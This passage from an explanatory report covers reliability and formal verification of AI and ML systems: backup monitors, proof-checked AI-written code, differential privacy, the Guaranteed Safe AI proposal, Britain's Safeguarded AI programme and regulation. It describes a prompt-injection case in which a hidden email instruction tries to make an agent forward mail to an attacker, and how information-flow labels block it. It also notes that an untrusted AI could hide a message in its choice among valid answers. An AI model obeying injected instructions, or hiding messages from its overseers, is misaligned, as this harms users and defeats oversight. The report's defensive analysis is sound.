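*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calculates how much a simple backup improves reliability. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The assessors required it to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design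 faults.

Assessors usually can't multiply the failure rates of two systems to estimate how often both will fail together, because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other, as with the hospital's tree and network.

Littlewood and Rushby get round this by using a different kind of probability for the simple system. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the chance that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one possible demand on which it would fail. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. Imperfection is a fact about the whole system, not about a particular demand, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this one. An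 assessor who knows both probabilities can therefore multiply them:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose the hospital's network misses 1 in 1,000 of the patients with a lactate above 4 and a blood pressure below 90. The analysts think there is a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake somewhere in the program that applies the simple rule. The chance that such a patient gets no alarm is then at most

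1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

By the rule of three, the analysts could support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 random patients of this kind and no failures. To support 1 in 100,000 by testing alone, they would need about 300,000 such patients, also with no failures.

The figure of 1 in 100 is a judgement, since nobody can count how often one particular program is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple program backed by strong evidence, such as a formal proof, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such figures.

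The calculation above also leaves out faults that affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for these and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which raises the total to about 2 in 100,000. As p_A and p_B fall, this term soon makes up most of the total. If both were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

The hospital may have a much larger shared fault, because the network and the rule use the same lactate value from the same machine. If the machine reads far too low for 1 patient in 2,000, both may fail to raise an alarm for that patient. The chance of a missed alarm would then be about 50 in 100,000, however carefully the analysts had proved the rule correct.

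An assessor's doubts about the two systems can also be linked. If the network fails in testing, the assessor may doubt that the developers understood the requirements for either system. Littlewood and Rushby use the same extra term to cover this, and they describe a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't need the term. Its motto is "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent sure that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to linked doubts for a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

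None of this helps with the 240 sepsis cases that the network misses each year. The tree misses 400, so it is certainly an imperfect detector of sepsis. Its p_B is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than the network's own miss rate. Running both models and raising the alarm if either does would still be useful. In the held-out test, this would have cut misses from the network's 24 to 18, with between 50 and 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for the network alone.

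### Wrong alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor can work exactly as specified and still do harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in May 1997. The designers of one monitor had assumed that any roll rate above 40 degrees a second was physically implausible. The plane was rolling faster than that, so the monitor treated accurate readings as a failure in part of the electronics and triggered a reset, which blanked the main instrument displays for a while. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the reset.

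Designers can also go too far in preventing false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge had given the pumps the right commands, but a fault kept the commands from arriving. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the plane's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier in the flight. They recommend using the system's safety case to decide what to monitor, rather than the detailed software requirements, because the mistake is often in those requirements.

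The design works best when the system has a safe state to fall back to. A reactor can shut down, and a needless shutdown mostly costs money. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. Sepsis treatment has no safe default either, since treating everyone would expose thousands of healthy people to drugs they don't need, and treating nobody would let patients die. Even adding alarms carries a risk, because nurses may stop responding to real ones if the backup rule raises too many false ones.

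### Checking each output

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer before anyone uses it. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in the language of Lean, a proof assistant, Lean can check every step, regardless of how the model found the proof or how often it makes mistakes. The same method works for software. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and the checker accepts or rejects the pair. Apart from bugs in the checker, the user gets a program that meets the specification or no program at all.

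Models have improved quickly at this. DafnyBench contains 782 programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, and the model has to supply missing hints that the verifier needs to complete its proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result in the original study was about 68 per cent of the programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 89.2 per cent for the best single model. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7 per cent, leaving 57 programs without a proof, with a system that keeps revising its answer in response to the verifier.

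Writing a whole program and its proof is harder, and success depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, the best of nine models succeeded on 76.4 per cent of one set of tasks in Dafny but only 30.7 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs. The best model succeeded on 38 per cent of 4,006 tasks in Lean. These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved an entire verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, though they had the original to follow.

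The checker can't detect errors in the specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the checker will accept it.

Such errors are common even in specifications written by experts. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean. Three AI systems wrote specifications, programs and proofs, and reported tasks that looked impossible. The paper concludes that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, many because they were too permissive. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Where the specification was sound, the systems produced a program and a valid proof for up to 92.3 per cent of the problems. In the original evaluation,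 the systems tested had completed the whole task, including writing a matching specification, for one of the 161 problems.

The audit suggests that for short programs, finding the proof is no longer the main difficulty. A buyer of verified code should therefore spend time on the specification and also run the code. Breen and colleagues found that verification and ordinary tests measure different aspects of a program.

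The hospital could use this approach for the code that converts lactate readings between units, because anyone can write down the right formula. It couldn't check a chatbot's medical advice this way, because nobody has a specification of good advice.

### Limiting what outside data can do

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files or send emails. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Nasr and colleagues showed that a filter that looks for these instructions may fail against new wording. The alternative is to accept that an attacker may fool the model and to limit what the model can do afterwards.

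In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one language model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, with no access to tools, reads outside data and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before each action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

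Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email, from an untrusted source, contains a hidden instruction to forward her latest message to an attacker. Once the model has read that email, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policy forbids the agent from sending email to outside addresses. The model may try to obey the instruction, but the software will block the email, however persuasive the instruction is.

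Strict labels would soon block much of the agent's ordinary work, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model where possible. It stores the text under a name such as "email 1", and the main model can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents. If a task depends on what the text says, a second model with no access to tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

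Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks and attacks. FIDES stopped every prompt injection when it had suitable policies. When they turned off the policy checks, every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through.

In the reported tests, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic agent when no policies were in force. With policies in force, it completed 8 per cent more than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1, a reasoning model. This is probably because a basic agent reads untrusted text directly, and the policies then block many of the actions it needs to take. Both models are now old, so the figures for current ones may differ.

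The protection reduces the agent's usefulness most when the agent has to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Copying a file to a colleague takes the same steps whatever the file contains, but to complete today's tasks on a to-do list, the agent must read the list and act on it. If outsiders can add items, no label can separate a real task from a malicious one. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, but Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of such requests and attackers can trick them into agreeing.

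The FIDES guarantee depends on correct labels. If an employee pastes an attacker's text into a trusted company document, FIDES will treat that text as trusted. The guarantee also assumes that the model, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions are trustworthy. It covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what the agent writes. An email can't make the agent send data to an attacker, but it could still make the agent's summary say that a late project is on time.

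### A guarantee about training

Developers can also prove something about the way they trained a model. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and an attacker may be able to extract them. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that are identical except that one record is missing from D′. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

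P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Small values of ε and δ give strong privacy. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose training without a person's record would produce a model that reveals a certain phrase with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Adding the record could raise the chance to at most 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ.

Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step. The program calculates how each record in a batch would change the model's weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any one record but makes learning less efficient. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with the number of records while the noise stays the same.

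*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each batch contained about 518,000 records. The team reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about 1 in 9 billion. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, had it continue the text, and found no memorised passages. Every earlier Gemma model trained without this protection had memorised some.

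The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the training data and older methods of Gemma 2, not Gemma 3. The loss is largest on factual questions, perhaps because a model has to learn rare facts from few records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the same three models' writing for factual accuracy. On science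 topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent, compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3 and 39.1 for GPT-2.

The guarantee protects individual sequences, not people or facts. The team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The effective ε for a passage with seven copies is therefore 14, which gives almost no protection because e^14 is about 1.2 million. Protection also weakens for a secret that appears on many web pages. Developers who apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to new data leave everything it learned earlier unprotected.

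To train its sepsis network with differential privacy, the hospital would have to decide what counts as a record. If each admission were a record, a patient with ten admissions would have an effective ε ten times the stated one. Treating all of a patient's admissions as one record would avoid this but require more noise for the same ε. With only 2,000 sepsis cases a year to learn from, the network might then miss more cases.

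## What proofs about frontier models would take

The checkers for Lean and Dafny programs let people use an AI system's answer without trusting the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems that act in the physical world. A frontier model would suggest an action, and a separate program would allow it only with a certificate that other people can check, either a proof or a proved limit on the chance of harm. The 17 researchers include Wing and Nora Ammann, who now runs a British programme that grew out of the idea.

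The researchers argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in the most capable systems. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months evaluating it. The researchers also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers achieved this with calculations and safety margins, without proving that any bridge would stay up.

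### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after each action the AI system might take. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces the certificate, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The hospital's lactate property needed no world model because it concerned only a network's inputs and outputs. A guarantee that no patient comes to harm would need one, because it depends on predicting what a treatment does to a patient.

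Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' impressions | Handwritten rules for limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
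| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the chance of failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

One example is translating software from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Suppose a laboratory machine uses an old C function to average two lactate readings, each stored as a whole number of hundredths.

- The world model says that every reading lies between 0 and 10,000, and that an attacker can send data to the machine but can't alter its memory.
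- The specification says that the Rust function must return the same average as the C function for every allowed pair of readings, and must never read memory outside its own data.
- A language model writes the Rust function and a proof, and the verifier checks each step. One step shows that two readings add up to at most 20,000, which fits easily in a 32-bit number, whose maximum is about 2.1 billion.

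The certificate covers all 100 million or so pairs of allowed readings. But if a broken sensor sends two readings of 2 billion, their sum overflows. C doesn't define the result, so the two functions may behave differently. The proof is still valid, but the world model incorrectly excluded such readings.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to take such doubts into account. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

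(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. Engineers have to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because no proof can supply it.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. The researchers suggest that the world model could instead allow for everything a person might do, and the verifier could check every case. The warehouse robot described earlier needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop from full speed. If a person might walk towards it at 2 metres a second, it needs 6 metres of clear floor to travel at full speed. This rule avoids predicting where people will walk, but in a crowded warehouse the robot would rarely reach full speed. If the world model allows for too many possibilities, the verifier could prove a machine safe only when it stays still.

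### Why language models resist direct proof

The proposal relies on checking what a model does because nobody can verify a frontier model's weights. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verifiers. The proposal's defenders largely agree with him on this.

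Checking a language model from outside is no easier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to get through them. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model must try every text in the worst case, because the model might fail on any text it skips. They see more hope for inputs with a strict structure, such as forms with fixed wording, because a verifier can then reason about the structure instead of each text.

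Developers could also train a model so that a small change in its input can never change its output much. But the layers' limits multiply, so if each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the limit for the whole model is 4,096 times the original change. Agarwal and colleagues add that such training keeps the model from focusing sharply on one word, which many tasks require.

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to check. Nobody has a formula for the harm a chatbot's advice can do, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that predicting it would take a very detailed world model. They also consider forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may fail once a capable system tries to satisfy it. A chatbot required to keep complaints low could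 talk users out of complaining.

Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty by replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, an older kind of model that is easier to analyse. It has a fixed number of states, and each move between them has a weight. The simplest automaton has one state, with weights of, say, 0.3 for the letter a, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for stopping. The text "ab" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 per cent.

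To convert the model into an automaton, the researchers first show that a program can calculate attention one token at a time by keeping a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the information they select. They then fill in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning and ending joined together. If every row is a mixture of the same r basic rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly on texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the automaton approximates the model with a bounded error.

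The table quickly becomes too large. With a two-letter alphabet and pieces of up to ten letters, it has about 4 million entries. With 50,000 tokens and pieces of only two tokens, it has about 6 × 10^18. Agarwal and colleagues say they haven't tried the method on a real transformer because the table would be too large. Their theory also covers only single-layer transformers, while even GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

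They can test whether a model's texts follow nearly the same probabilities as a known automaton's. If the differences in probability across all texts add up to less than 0.01, the model's chance of producing a text from any given set is at most half a percentage point higher than the automaton's. So if the automaton never produces a forbidden phrase, the model produces it in fewer than 1 text in 200. This guarantee is statistical because the test works from samples. Their theorem is also overstated. According to it, the test will accept every model below the tolerance and reject every one above it, but no finite sample can separate two models that are just on either side of the tolerance.

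A result about guardrails, the rules developers add to make a model refuse dangerous requests, supports the same conclusion. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (NIST, 2026). A system that refused every request would withstand all such prompts, so the result can only apply to systems that keep answering open-ended requests. It doesn't rule out a checker that requires a valid proof, because no prompt can make an invalid proof valid.

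### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's main critics, argues that scientists don't have the world models the proposal requires. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that could verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need data on the body's starting state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of one human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

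Defenders answer that a narrower proof would be enough. A safety board could approve a list of sequences, and engineers could prove that a DNA-making machine will produce nothing else. That looks feasible, but it gives up on judging arbitrary sequences, and the board would still have to decide what is safe by ordinary scientific methods. A more ambitious proposal is to check only whether a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, which defenders accept for the sake of caution. It is still disputed whether anyone could show that such a check would never clear a virus that can enter human cells. The check would also miss toxins, which can harm people without infecting them.

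Dickson similarly argues that a developer who wants to prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread false beliefs can't know who will read it or where they will post it. Defenders of the approach concede that it doesn't suit chatbots and recommend it for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. The two sides still disagree about how much valuable work falls within such fields.

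Dickson's third objection is that physical machines can fail even when their software is flawless. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this didn't guarantee a landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

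Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. They describe a plan to certify sensors and chips first, then build larger systems from these parts, with devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. But a proof about a chip's design doesn't establish that the chip in a particular machine matches the design. Somebody has to inspect the factory or the chip, and we don't yet know how reliable that inspection can be.

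Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer has to show that the world model is accurate instead of showing that the AI system is safe. He would rather developers list the threats that worry them and argue directly about each one. The defenders' best answer is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and developers who build a world model write theirs down, where a regulator can challenge them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a backup when they differ. Some critics reply that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. That seems unfair, because a conditional guarantee is still useful to someone who can check the condition, though the word "guaranteed" may lead the public to expect more.

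Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because the system might rely on knowledge that no person can audit. The system also needs only one plan to work, whereas the world model has to cover every plan the system might try.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the proposal that AI write verified software instead of acting for itself. He supports writing such software but expects general AI systems to outperform it at many tasks. A tool that only gives answers is also easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and send each answer to a robot. Defenders of the proposal hope secure infrastructure could stop such agents from doing serious harm, but operators would have to protect a great many systems in time.

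### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first leader. ARIA's original plan, much of which has since changed, was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents and offer guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

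| Part | Original plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates | The same, with more money and a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity |
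| Wider goal | International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Making society more resilient |

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon provide most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also made the changes because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it, so this undermined the original plan more seriously than any technical setback.

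Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In her May 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The same month, ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. According to its call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six teams will work in eight-week rounds. They will build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate red team with full access to their work will attack it for a week, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA has not yet named the teams and now accepts further proposals on a rolling basis.

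Cybersecurity suits the method because the world model can be fairly small. An attacker who can only send data over a network can exploit only how code behaves on hardware, which engineers can describe far more completely than a human body. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by a red team, including on a crewed helicopter. But ARIA estimates that attacks of this kind account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers' software.

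The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and modelled the chains mathematically. ARIA has not reported a working system in the physical world with a safety certificate, so the programme has not yet tested the proposal's central claim.

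### What better theorem proving would change

The labor required to write proofs has been one of the main obstacles. ARIA reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. AI systems now write many such proofs, as their success rates on Dafny and Lean tasks show.

Better provers could also help with physical machines. Under Ammann's plan, AI would search for certificates, such as a quantity that falls at every step until a machine reaches a safe state. Such a quantity may be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

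An untrusted AI system could still misuse its freedom to choose between valid answers. If a task has 1,024 correct solutions, the system can hide a ten-bit message in its choice. Defenders suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. Many useful tasks, including most programming, have more than one correct answer, so they would need a looser limit.

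Even if AI makes proofs easy to find, somebody still has to write the specification and check the world model. Suppose finding proofs takes 80 per cent of the work on a verified component. If AI did that part instantly, the project would go five times as fast, and people would spend all their time on the other 20 per cent. They might also have far more to review. If AI agents produced 1,000 verified components a week and 1 specification in 100 had a serious mistake, ten faulty components a week would have valid proofs. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete or a threat model may leave out a real form of attack.

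AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the sorting specification that accepts an empty list, the AI could show the programmer that output and ask whether it should count as correct, which the programmer could answer at once. But neither this method nor a theorem prover can settle questions about the world. It takes measurements to find out whether a sensor ever reports 2 billion, or whether a drug is safe for a patient with a rare disease.

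### Results that would count as progress

Several results would be good evidence for the proposal well before anyone could certify a frontier model.

- A verified firewall, which Dalrymple has named as a likely first demonstration, protects a real power or water network and survives attacks by a red team with full access to its design.
- The builders of verified systems publish every later failure and state whether the cause was the proof, the specification, the world model or the hardware.
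- Reviewers find a known share of the mistakes that someone has deliberately planted in specifications, and do so as fast as AI agents write new ones.
- A machine with a neural controller runs for a year under a certificate, and its monitor records how often events fell outside the world model.
- A regulator or rival company checks a certificate without the developer's help and confirms that it applies to the system in use.
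- Researchers convert a trained transformer with several layers into a weighted automaton at a cost that doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text.
- A verifier proves a property of a useful language model for every text that fits a realistic template, where the property concerns the words themselves instead of small changes to the numbers that represent them.

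## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

None of the main rules for machine learning in aviation, medicine, consumer credit or the EU's high-risk category requires a mathematical proof about a trained model. Regulators rely on tests, clinical studies, written procedures and monitoring. Aviation is the only one of the four where a proof clearly counts as evidence toward meeting the rules.

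| Setting | Main texts | Proof | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA's guidance on machine learning, with a joint SAE/EUROCAE standard | Credited | A controlled development process and tests across stated operating conditions |
| Medical devices, US | FDA device rules and guidance on planned changes | Absent | Studies on patients or their records |
| Consumer credit, US | Regulation B and the 2026 guidance on model risk | Absent | Reasons for each refusal, and checks of predictions against results |
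| High-risk systems, EU | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Absent, though a developer could offer one | Declared accuracy and tests against thresholds set in advance |

### Aircraft and medical devices

Manufacturers can already use proofs in place of some tests of ordinary aircraft software, under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard. But under the main standard, engineers are expected to trace every piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed a substitute called learning assurance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The applicant states the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training data cover them, records how it trained the model, and tests the model on separate data, then again on the aircraft's computer.

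Suppose a network uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway in daylight and without snow. The applicant needs images from across that range of conditions. EASA's paper lists formal methods among the ways to check that a model is stable and robust, so the applicant could also prove that small changes in brightness barely affect the estimate. The proof would support only part of the application, and the applicant would still need the images for the rest.

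The concept paper is guidance, not law, and covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA began consulting on formal rules in late 2025. The joint standard from the industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, describes a development process for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they are used in flight. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are models of this kind, and proofs about them would fit such a process well.

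The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical software mainly by how it performs on patients. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, based on clinical data. A company that wanted to sell the hospital's two models would also have to report how many cases each one misses and how many false alarms it raises. The 160 extra cases the network detects each year would probably help an application more than the proof about the tree.

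Test results for a model may not apply after it is retrained. A 2022 US law therefore lets device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts it, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

For the sepsis network, the plan might allow yearly retraining on new records, provided each new version misses no more of 1,000 fresh sepsis cases than the old one and raises no more false alarms. The maker could also require a verifier to prove the lactate property again for every version. The FDA doesn't ask for this check, but it would catch a fault that the 1,000 cases might not reveal.

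### Consumer credit

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually used. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

A lender can easily explain a refusal if it uses a scorecard that adds up points, because it can list the factors that lost the applicant the most points. Explaining a refusal by a tree ensemble is harder. Suppose an ensemble refuses people only when they have both high debts and a short credit history. Changing either one would have led to approval, so one explanation program might give the debts as the reason and another the history. The duty to explain refusals therefore favours readable models, although it doesn't forbid complex ones. It applies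 to one refusal at a time, so a lender can meet it without knowing how the model treats every possible applicant.

Regulation B also contains a rule that a verifier could partly check. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but it may not give applicants aged 62 or over a less favourable value than the younger age group it favours most. For a tree, a natural version of this rule is that when two applicants differ only in age, the older one must never score lower. A verifier could prove this in the same way as the lactate property. The law doesn't require such a proof, only that the lender develop the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time.

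Banks also follow guidance on managing the risks of their models. For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models.

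The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Reviewers first examine a model's design, assumptions and data. They then compare its outputs with what happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones. Finally, they monitor the model as customers and markets change. Where theory is hard to evaluate, reviewers may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance gives formal proof no role in validation.

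The Federal Reserve counts complexity as a source of risk and expects more rigorous testing of complex models, so a bank that uses a small decision tree may have less testing to do. The Fed's guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical basis, but a tree trained on past loans would probably still count as a model, since statistics determined its thresholds.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it, provided it monitors the model more closely or limits its use.

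The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank can therefore use it for a model that scores loans, but has only general risk-management principles for a chatbot that discusses those loans with customers. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and AI agents.

### The EU's high-risk systems

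The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 9 requires tests against measures and probability thresholds the developer has chosen in advance. These requirements are worded like statistical guarantees, but the Act doesn't set numerical values for the levels or thresholds.

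Robustness has a wider meaning in the Act than in the verification competitions. It covers faults, errors and inconsistencies, and developers may achieve it partly with backup systems. A proof of local robustness would therefore meet only part of the requirement. The Simplex design, which keeps a simple controller in reserve, may fit Article 15 better than a proof about the network.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed directly in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers will assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. European standards bodies are meant to work out the details, and their choices will largely determine whether a developer gains anything by proving a model safe.

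### How a safety case works

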